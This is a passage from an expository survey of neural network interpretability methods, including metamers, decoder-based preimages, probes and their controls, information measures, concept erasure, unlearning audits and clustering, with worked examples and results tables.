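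Other networks also failed to recognise most of a standard network's late-layer metamers. The metamers people recognised tended to be the ones other networks recognised, with a correlation of at least 0.86 in both vision and hearing. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not something the task requires it to ignore.

The experiments show that a late layer gives nearly the same activations to a photograph of a dog and to some patch of noise, but the layer may still separate all the real photographs that anyone cares about. A user is very unlikely to submit that patch of noise, and training never penalised the network for its response to it. Passing the test isn't informative on its own. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the originals. The search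 also doesn't sample the ε-preimage evenly, so its results can't be used to estimate what proportion of the preimage looks like noise.

### Metamers for several networks, and for graphs

If much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, then an image that matches a photograph in several networks should be easier to recognise than one that matches it in only one. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They adjusted an image with ten steps of gradient descent using one network, then ten using the next, and so on in rotation. They used groups of three or four networks and matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

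This worked for convolutional networks, the older design for image recognition. Metamers from the late layers of such a group stayed recognisable, while those from single networks did not. Groups of standard vision transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often labelled wrongly. The study had no human participants, so it judged whether images were recognisable by the labels that about 25 other networks gave them. Feather and colleagues' correlation makes these labels a reasonable substitute for human judgement of ordinary metamers, but the natural-looking images that other networks mislabelled suggest that they aren't always a good one.

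An image that matches a target's representation to within ε in several networks lies in the overlap of their ε-preimages. It can show differences that all the networks ignore, but it will understate what any one of them ignores. Someone auditing a single network needs metamers made for that network alone, even if they look strange.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links between them. For example, a graph neural network might classify a scientific paper using its own features and those of papers linked to it by citations.

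They also give a formula for how many independent directions the search can move in. Suppose the features of a node and its neighbours combine into a list of d numbers. The layer's Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each of these numbers. Its rank, r, is the number of independent directions of change that affect the output. The remaining d − r directions are free, meaning that small changes along them don't affect the output. For the sum x₁ + x₂, d is 2 and r is 1, and the one free direction is to raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the same amount. The Jacobian of a layer with 64 outputs has a rank of at most 64, so if the layer receives 1,000 numbers, at least 936 directions are free.

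In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the links fixed and searched for new features whose first-layer activations matched those of the original features. They compared the new features with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For one standard network on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers, the similarity was only 0.11, yet the network gave 96% of the nodes the same label as before. Wider layers reduced this insensitivity, as the formula suggests, and so did replacing the ReLU with a function that doesn't turn all negative numbers into zero.

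The cosine similarity of 0.11 is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues use cosine similarity in place of human judgement because people can't recognise a paper from a long list of features. But Cora's features are yes-or-no values, mostly "no", so two real papers on the same topic might also have few features in common. Comparing pairs of real papers from the same class would help show whether 0.11 is unusually low.

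They also tried to change the links while keeping the features. The resulting graphs were almost identical to the originals, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. They take this to suggest that these networks have no structural metamers. However, a link is either present or absent, so gradient descent can only approximate the effect of adding or removing one. A better search might find metamers, so failing to find any is much weaker evidence than finding one would be.

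### Generating inputs with a trained decoder

Text raises the same difficulty as links, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network, a decoder, to generate inputs that produce a given activation. This also keeps the search closer to the kind of input the model normally receives.

In their notation, an input x belongs to the ε-preimage of an activation z if D(f(x), z) ≤ ε, where f(x) is the activation that x produces and the researcher chooses both the distance measure D and the threshold ε. The method has four steps:

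1. Run many inputs through the model and store each activation with the input that produced it.
2. Train the decoder to reproduce the input, one token at a time, from the activation.
3. Give the decoder the activation of interest and generate many inputs. Extra randomness in the sampling, or noise added to the activation, makes these more varied.
4. Run every generated input through the original model, measure its distance from z, and sort the inputs into those inside and those outside the threshold.

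The last step keeps false members out of the set even if the decoder is bad. But the decoder can still miss some kinds of member, which would lead a reader to overestimate what the activation encodes. For instance, if the decoder wrote only sentences about John, the activation would seem to encode John even if sentences about Mary also produced it.

Huang and colleagues' simplest case is a small transformer that counts letters. Given a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it must output how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, which here is 8. The model has two layers and is right 99.5% of the time. They measure distance as ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖, because the size of activations varies between layers, and set ε to 0.1.

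They took an input with a question about the letter g, which occurred three times, and examined three activations. The first two come from the position of the g that follows the bar, one before and one after the first layer's feed-forward step, a small network that processes each position separately. The third comes from the second layer, at the colon, where the model makes its prediction.

| Activation | Letter asked about, in inputs within 0.1 | Its count in those inputs |
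|---|---|---|
| At the letter, before the feed-forward step | always g | 3 or 4 |
| At the letter, after the feed-forward step | always g | always 3 |
| At the colon, in the second layer | varies | always 3 |

From this, one can infer that the first layer counts the letter, and its feed-forward step makes the count more distinct. The second layer then copies the count to the colon, but little of the letter's identity, because the answer no longer depends on it. Huang and colleagues confirmed this procedure by replacing activations with ones from an input that differed in a single character. Replacing the attention output at either the letter or the colon alone accounted for the whole change in the prediction.

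Inputs can fall inside the same ε-preimage even though the model still distinguishes them, as the first two rows show. Before the feed-forward step, inputs with three and four g's share an ε-preimage, but afterwards the two counts are clearly apart. The feed-forward step works only from the activation at that position, so the activation must already have contained a small difference that the threshold hid.

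### How the threshold changes the conclusion

Huang and colleagues show how the reading changes with ε. In another counting example, the letter m occurred five times. In the decoder's closest inputs, the letter asked about was nearly always m or t, it occurred five times, and the strings were of similar length. Slightly further away, other letters appeared, but the count was still five in every sampled input within a distance of 0.1. The first input with a count of six was at 0.124. A small ε therefore suggests that the activation encodes something about the letter, the count and the length. A larger ε leaves only the count and the length, and an even larger one would blur the count. The researchers argue that these readings differ in detail but don't contradict each other, and they recommend looking at the whole range of distances before choosing a threshold to summarise it.

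Looking only at the nearest inputs can be misleading. In a transformer that adds three-digit numbers, Huang and colleagues examined the activation at the plus sign after 982. The nearest inputs also began with 98 or a similar number, but no two possible inputs had activations more than 0.0184 apart, so with ε at 0.1 every input belongs to the same set. The model's answers barely changed when they replaced this activation with its average over many inputs, so the model didn't use the first number there, even though it could be read from the activation at least roughly.

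The choice of distance also matters. For a task about names in GPT-2 Small, Huang and colleagues preferred cosine distance, which ignores the length of the activations, although ordinary distance gave similar results. Both measures treat all directions in the activation space alike, but later layers may respond strongly to a short step in one direction and not at all to a long step in another. An ideal distance would reflect these differences, and the researchers leave this to future work.

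The addition model also shows how a merger can explain an error. The first digit of a sum depends on the hundreds digits and any carry from the tens. Huang and colleagues found that the model didn't consistently pass on carries that began in the ones place. For example, in 362 + 437 = 799 and 365 + 437 = 802, the tens digits add up to 9, so only the carry from the ones place decides whether the answer begins with 7 or 8. A model that treats the two sums alike when producing the first digit must get one of them wrong. According to the study, this flaw accounts for all the model's mistakes, which affect about 2% of the test sums.

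This method found the missing carry without anyone having to suspect it in advance. That is an advantage over a probe, which tests only for a property that someone has thought of. The generated inputs also showed that when the tens digits added up to 9, some of the same model's activations recorded only the sum, so 7 + 2 and 6 + 3 looked alike. The digits remained more distinct for other sums.

Addition has few enough possible inputs for the researchers to check the decoder against all of them. For the activations they checked, the decoder gave every member of the ε-preimage a reasonable chance of appearing. This check is impossible with ordinary text, so they suggest writing counterexamples by hand and confirming that these fall outside the threshold. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters. A person also has to read the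 samples for each activation, although in a trial the language model Claude 3 summarised most of them correctly.

### Mining pairs of real photographs

The remaining approach uses only natural inputs. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs of photographs that one network represents as similar and another represents as different.

CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and many vision-language models use it as their image encoder, the part that turns a picture into activations for the language model. To find different images that CLIP represents as nearly the same, Tong and colleagues compared it with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity between its two images was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called such pairs "CLIP-blind". They then inspected the pairs for differences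 and wrote a simple question about each one, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Their test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing gives about 25%. Of the models that Tong and colleagues tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than guessing would, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points below people. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Even if each of their errors fell in a different pair, they would have got about 91% of the pairs right.

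The researchers sorted the questions into nine visual patterns with GPT-4's help. They then tested ten versions of CLIP and related models directly by having each one match two images with two short descriptions. The table gives the original CLIP model's score and the best score of the ten on each pattern.

| Visual pattern | Original CLIP | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
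| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relation | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. Each pattern has just 15 items, so one item changes a score by 6.7 points and small differences mean little. The scores also date from early 2024, and newer systems have since replaced the models tested. The scores are evidence that the search finds real weaknesses, but they don't measure how well current systems do.

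The search results depend on the reference network, so a different one would produce a different list of patterns. If CLIP and DINOv2 both represent two photographs as similar, the search misses the pair, even if a person would easily see the difference. DINOv2 may also separate photographs that differ in ways nobody cares about, which is why the researchers had to inspect the pairs themselves. The nine patterns are therefore things that CLIP represents less distinctly than DINOv2 does, and an auditor can't assume that the list is complete.

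### When similar activations still carry the difference

Tong and colleagues reason that if CLIP represents two visibly different images as similar, it must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. This doesn't follow from the similarity alone. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the large first coordinate dominates, yet a linear classifier can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second. The similarity threshold of 0.95 that Tong and colleagues use isn't very strict either. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are about 0.32 apart, over three times the distance that Huang and colleagues allowed in the counting task. Real activations can also lie close together and remain easy to separate, as they did in the image classifiers that nearly merged aeroplanes with dogs.

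CLIP's low scores on the matching test are stronger evidence, but the test uses the image vectors in only one way, by comparing them with the vectors for descriptions. If the descriptions "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" have nearly the same vector, CLIP fails the test even if the image vectors clearly differ. The fault could then lie in how CLIP represents the text.

Tong and colleagues also found that vision-language models tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. For two models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation with CLIP's performance across the nine patterns was above 0.7. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The encoder may lose the information, so that the language model can't recover it, or the information may be present but so faint that any model has trouble using it without special training. Mixing DINOv2's activations into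 LLaVA improved its answers to such questions. This shows that a different encoder can make the details easier to use, but leaves open whether CLIP had discarded them.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) compared models' wrong answers with what the encoder retained. The study gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven very simple visual tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or saying whether two circles touch. Their accuracy averaged 58% across the tasks, compared with 24% for guessing and an expected 100% for people. They averaged 57% on the crossing lines and 87% on the circles. Most models did better when the shapes were farther apart, and some came close to 100%.

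Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models, from the LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5 families. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on both the line task and the circle task. The researchers tested activations before and after the layer that converts the encoder's output for the language model. The image encoders of these two models had kept the distinction, and it apparently survived the conversion. The researchers conclude that the models have difficulty turning it into a correct answer in words.

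The result is limited because the study could not put probes inside the commercial models, whose average of 58% is the more striking figure, and it probed only two of the seven tasks. A probe is also trained on labelled examples of one exact task, while the language model has to handle any question about any picture. The difference in activations between circles that touch and circles that don't may be small. A probe trained on that difference can amplify it, but the language model may never have learned to. This would also explain why more space between the shapes helped.

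Wrong answers about a mined pair therefore don't show whether the encoder erased the difference, nearly merged the two images, or kept the difference in a form that the language model doesn't use. The 150 pairs, spread over nine patterns, are too few to train a reliable probe to find out which happened. An auditor who has found one pair of dogs facing opposite ways needs many more pictures that differ in the same respect. Pictures that differ in direction are easy to make by mirroring photographs, but pictures that differ in viewpoint or physical structure would take more work.

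## What does a probe show, and what does its failure show?

An auditor with a few hundred pictures of dogs facing left and right can train a probe to find out whether an image encoder's activations distinguish the two directions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each input with the property of interest.
2. Run the inputs through the network and store their activations at one layer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
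3. Train a small model to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test that model on inputs held back from training.

For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · R(x) + b)

where R(x) is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. Because the probe answers "yes" on one side of the flat boundary w · R(x) + b = 0 and "no" on the other, it works well only if a flat boundary roughly separates the two groups.

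The mass-mean probe is simpler still. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtracted the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and used the difference as w. They built null probes in the same way from sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a probe as successful only if it beat the null probes significantly and by at least 5%. They chose this margin by testing the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect. Scores there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%. By this standard, grammaticality was readable in a wide range of the 25 language models they studied, and related properties such as plausibility didn't fully explain the result.

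A high score on held-out inputs shows that this kind of probe can recover the property, or something that accompanies it in the test data, from the activations. A low score shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not recover the property. For example, no linear probe can classify all four coloured shapes correctly by the match property, even though the representation (c, s) determines the answer.

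### What a high score can rest on

A probe that predicts a property may have learned something correlated with it instead. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven models to predict learners' language proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. They scored agreement with human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average score was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, and 0.379 when they came from a collection left out of training. The probes' advantage over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

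Non-linear probes did no better at avoiding this drop. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned features of the collections, such as topic, language and type of task. The collections also differ in how people rated the essays, so inconsistent labels may explain part of the drop. Either way, testing on held-back essays from the same collections didn't reveal the problem. The same concern applies to probes meant to detect lies.

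A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could identify each word and output the label it usually has.

To measure this, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

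| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

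Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe with both the linguistic task and the control task.

This explanation also points to a weakness in the measure, because low selectivity can come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. The labels depend only on the word, so a representation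 that encodes the word also encodes them.

A good control isolates the most likely shortcut in a given study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position and removes everything else. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

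### Counting the cost of a probe

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one found a simple rule and the other needed a complicated one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the difference in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. But Bob also needs the probe, so the description length is

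bits to describe the probe + Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

For example, 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 152 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the probe. The total is 252 bits if the description takes 100, but 1,052 if it takes 900, in which case Alice would do better to send the labels without the probe.

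Voita and Titov estimate description length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits a small block of labels, sender and receiver both train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next, larger block. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe becomes accurate after a few blocks and the later blocks take few bits.

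Voita and Titov measured description length with a variational code and an online code on Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels. The description lengths differed much more clearly, at 85 and 470 kilobits with the variational code and 96 and 515 with the online code. At the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative, but the random labels still took more bits to describe (267 kilobits against 163 with the variational code). Description length also changed little across ten probe designs, while accuracy and selectivity depended on the design.

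### Usable information

Usable information measures what a given class of readers can extract if it uses the best reader in the class. Xu and colleagues call the class V. The usable information that a representation R contains about a property Y is

I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average log loss, in bits per label, that any reader in V can achieve with access to R. H_V(Y) is the lowest without R. If V contains every possible reader, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

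We can calculate this for the four coloured shapes, where R = (c, s), Y is the match property, and all four objects are equally likely. Half the objects are matches, so a reader without R does best by giving each answer probability 1/2, which makes H_V(Y) 1 bit.

Now let V contain all linear probes, which compute a score z = a·c + b·s + d and give "match" the probability σ(z). Write y = +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The cost of a label is then log₂(1 + e^(−yz)), which falls as yz rises. The values of yz are:

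- a + b + d for the red square
- −a + b − d for the red circle
- a − b − d for the blue square
- −a − b + d for the blue circle

These add up to zero whatever the weights, so a reader can gain confidence on one object only by giving it up on another. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the drops in confidence add at least as much loss as the gains remove. The average loss is therefore never below its value at yz = 0, which is 1 bit. So H_V(Y | R) = 1 and I_V = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

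If V also contains probes that multiply the coordinates, one of them can compute z = k·c·s. Then yz = k for every object, and the log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). This is 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows, so I_V = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

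Linear readers extract 0 bits even though one of them, c + s − 1, classifies three of the four objects correctly. That reader wrongly gives the blue circle only a 5% chance of being a match. Its log loss is 4.4 bits on the blue circle and 0.45 bits on each of the other three objects, so the average is 1.44 bits, more than the loss from ignoring the representation. If V allowed a reader to keep only the sign of its score and then choose sensible probabilities, the usable information would be 0.31 bits. A full description of a class of linear readers therefore also has to specify how they may turn scores into probabilities.

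The measure also captures how the later layer helped linear readers by computing u and v. The layer lost information overall, but the information about matches that these readers could use rose from 0 bits to 1. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that expressing results in bits allows many comparisons on a common scale. It also gives a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the input.

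### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that cannot easily learn random labels, which usually means simple ones. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, and they see no difference between learning the task and finding the structure in the representation.

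Their argument follows from how a probe's errors enter the estimate. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) treats a probe as an approximation, q, to the true probabilities of the labels given the representation, p. The probe's expected cost on new data is

H(Y | R) + D(p ‖ q)

where H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for a perfect reader, and D(p ‖ q) is the additional cost of using q instead of p, which is never negative. Subtracting the probe's cost from H(Y) therefore gives at most the true mutual information. Every imperfect probe underestimates it, and the probe with the lowest cost comes closest. Deliberately weakening a probe makes the estimate worse.

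The derivation is correct, but mutual information may not be what the researcher wants to know. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation loses no information about the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The injectivity theorem implies that language models' representations almost always meet this condition, even with random weights. The ideal probe would therefore give every layer the same score, which wouldn't show what training had achieved.

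Simple and strong probes both have a use, because they measure usable information for different classes of readers. An auditor who suspects that a layer has erased a distinction should use the strongest probe available and plenty of data, since a weak probe may fail even when the distinction is still there. A simple probe's success is better evidence that the network has made a distinction easy for its later layers to read. But even the strongest probe's failure can't prove that two representations are identical, because the difference may be too small or too intricate to learn from the available examples.

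### Predicting the activations from the properties

When labels are correlated, probes leave it unclear which property the representation encodes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead predict the activations from the properties. Their encoding probe is a linear regression whose inputs are all the properties the researcher has thought of. It measures the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in activations that the regression fails to predict. The researcher then removes one property, refits the regression, and records how much the unexplained variance rises.

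Suppose again that nine in ten red objects are square and nine in ten blue ones are round, with equal numbers of each colour. An ordinary probe predicts shape well even from a representation that holds only colour. An encoding probe that uses both properties predicts that representation perfectly, so its unexplained variance is 0. Removing shape from the encoding probe leaves the unexplained variance at 0, but removing colour raises it to 0.36, which correctly identifies colour as the property the representation contains.

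Shen and colleagues tested the method on wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show which property has more influence on the activations. In the encoding probe, removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, the speaker's identity accounted for nearly all the explained variance, though an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with better than baseline accuracy.

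They also checked whether BERT, an older text model, only appeared to encode grammar because certain words usually fill certain grammatical roles. Removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when the regression still had features for each word's meaning and form. Grammar therefore made its own contribution, though it contributed less than the words did. However, a richer description of the words might account for part of grammar's apparent contribution.

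An encoding probe measures how much of the activations' variation a property explains, not how accurately the property can be decoded from them. In the representation (c, 0.001 × s), shape accounts for a millionth of the variance, but it can be recovered perfectly if there is no noise. The regression is also linear, so it would miss a coordinate that stored c × s unless the researcher included the match property as a feature. Like ordinary probes, an encoding probe doesn't test whether the network uses what it encodes.

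### Erasing a property to see whether the network uses it

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the activations and running the rest of the network on the result. If the output changes, the network seems to have used the property. This conclusion depends on removing the property completely and removing nothing else.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is one method of removal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula as

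r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where h is an activation, μ is the average activation, and Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the direction in which the averages of the two groups differ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the scaling. Subtracting the result gives both groups the same average while changing the activations as little as possible.

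When two classes have equal averages, no linear reader can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. This is called linear guardedness, and it holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. The match property satisfies it before any erasure, because matches and mismatches both average (0, 0). LEACE would therefore change nothing, and a reader that multiplies the coordinates would still identify every match.

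When a network encodes two related properties, erasing one can distort its representation of the other. In the example of the correlated shapes, with R = (c, s) and the proportions above, using LEACE to erase colour sets the first coordinate to zero and changes the second from s to s − 0.8 × c.

| Object | Share of objects | Before | Second coordinate after erasing colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 45% | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
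| Red circle | 5% | (1, −1) | −1.8 |
| Blue square | 5% | (−1, 1) | 1.8 |
| Blue circle | 45% | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |

Red and blue objects now both average 0, as the guarantee requires. But all four values still differ, so a non-linear probe can recover colour perfectly. Among squares alone, even a linear probe can separate the two colours, whose values are 0.2 and 1.8. The erasure has also damaged the information about shape, because the two most common objects, which were 2 units apart in shape, are now only 0.4 apart.

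He and colleagues found all these effects in real networks. They used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' representations of celebrity faces, then trained new probes to recover them. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On the data used for the erasure, linear probes scored exactly 0.5. On new faces, they averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while small non-linear networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

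They also studied chest X-rays, in which a tube in the chest often accompanies a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube from the representation reduced a linear probe's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, but reduced a non-linear probe's score only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest probe for the tube still scored 0.771 after the erasure, down from 0.870. A variant of the erasure that equalises the averages within each diagnosis hid the tube about equally well and lowered the linear lung probe's score by only 0.042 instead of 0.176.

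These results limit what linear erasure can show about whether a network uses a property. If the network's output changes after the erasure, the cause may be damage to a correlated property. If the output stays the same, the later layers, which are non-linear, may have recovered the property from what remained. This recovery may also have happened in the bracket-sequence networks, whose output barely changed after researchers deleted the directions the probes had found.

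### Answers that disappear from the output but not from the activations

Developers sometimes need to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a language model. Retraining it from scratch without the relevant texts is expensive, so they usually apply a shorter round of training called unlearning. They often judge its success by whether the model still produces the unwanted answers. Two studies from 2026 used probes to look for remaining traces of the knowledge in models' internal representations.

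Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used a dataset of facts about invented authors, some of whom the model was supposed to forget. They trained two linear probes, one on the original model's final-layer activations and one on the unlearned model's, to predict whether a text belonged to the set to be forgotten and to agree with each other. They measured residual knowledge as the usable information in these shared predictions. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, along with forget quality, a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one retrained without the texts to be forgotten.

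| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The retrained model serves as a control, and its score of almost zero suggests that the probes weren't simply recognising the texts by their wording. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attacks that restore forgotten answers through further training, at 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families. The correlation for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text was 0.39 to 0.51. But the probes detected only which texts the model was meant to forget, and a model could retain that distinction without retaining the facts.

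Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to recover the facts themselves. They first proved that a model's activations can still encode a fact that can't be recovered from its output. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score per token. If moving the activation in some direction changes all the scores by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change, so information stored along that direction doesn't affect the output. As in the toy example, the information is readable but not used. Unlearning can produce this condition by changing only the final matrix.

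They then trained a generative probe, which writes out an answer instead of choosing a label, at each layer. They started each probe as a copy of the unlearned model's final matrix, trained it on 80% of the questions about the material to be forgotten, and tested it on the other 20%. One question was in which year a television presenter had hosted a stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. On several datasets, the probes recovered more than the models' own outputs did.

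RMU, which had the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit, did much worse here. It changes activations directly and had performed well against linear probes in earlier work. It also had the best score on multiple-choice questions from a dataset about biological weapons, with 31.2 against 42.5 for NPO and 41.6 for SimNPO (lower is better). Yet generative probes recovered more from RMU's activations than from NPO's or SimNPO's. The two studies used different models and looked for different things, but together they show how much the verdict on an unlearning method can depend on the probe.

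The generative probes are large, and some training and test questions concern the same invented author, so a probe could learn facts from its own training data. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the material would show how much this matters, but the main results don't include that test. In the other study, the retrained model helped to rule out this problem.

Relearning tests provide separate evidence. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely a model's continuations matched news articles it was supposed to forget. Unlearning with NPO reduced this score from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of further training on a small part of the material raised it to 41.5. Some of that rise may come from the articles used in the retraining. On knowledge questions about the news, unlearning reduced the score only from 63.7 to 41.3, so some answers still appeared in the output even before retraining.

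The researchers' own method, PARS, trains the model to defeat generative probes at several layers while it unlearns. On the news articles, it reduced the score to 0.9, but relearning raised it to 26.8, which is better than NPO's 41.5 but still far above what one would expect if the articles had left no trace.

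## What do clusters of activations reveal?

Clustering doesn't require anyone to label a property in advance, as probing does. It groups activations that lie close together, and a researcher then looks for what the inputs in each group have in common. Researchers usually take a cluster to be a set of inputs that the network treats alike. This assumes that nearby activations have similar effects on the network's output, and that the groups come from the network rather than the clustering method.

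K-means clustering starts with k centres, a number the researcher chooses. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between the activations and their assigned centres.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Definitions of "closest" vary. Ward's method, for example, merges the pair whose union adds least to the total squared distance. The merging stops at a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups uses of words by meaning, tries both k-means with a fixed number of clusters and agglomerative clustering with a distance threshold, which lets the number of clusters depend on the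 data.

### How the settings decide which differences disappear

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to red light and one that responds to blue. Its activations are (4, 0) for a bright red light, (1, 0) for a dim red one, (0, 4) for a bright blue one and (0, 1) for a dim blue one. The table shows the best grouping under several settings.

| Method | Groups | Differences that disappear |
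|---|---|---|
| K-means, 2 clusters | Both reds; both blues | Bright against dim |
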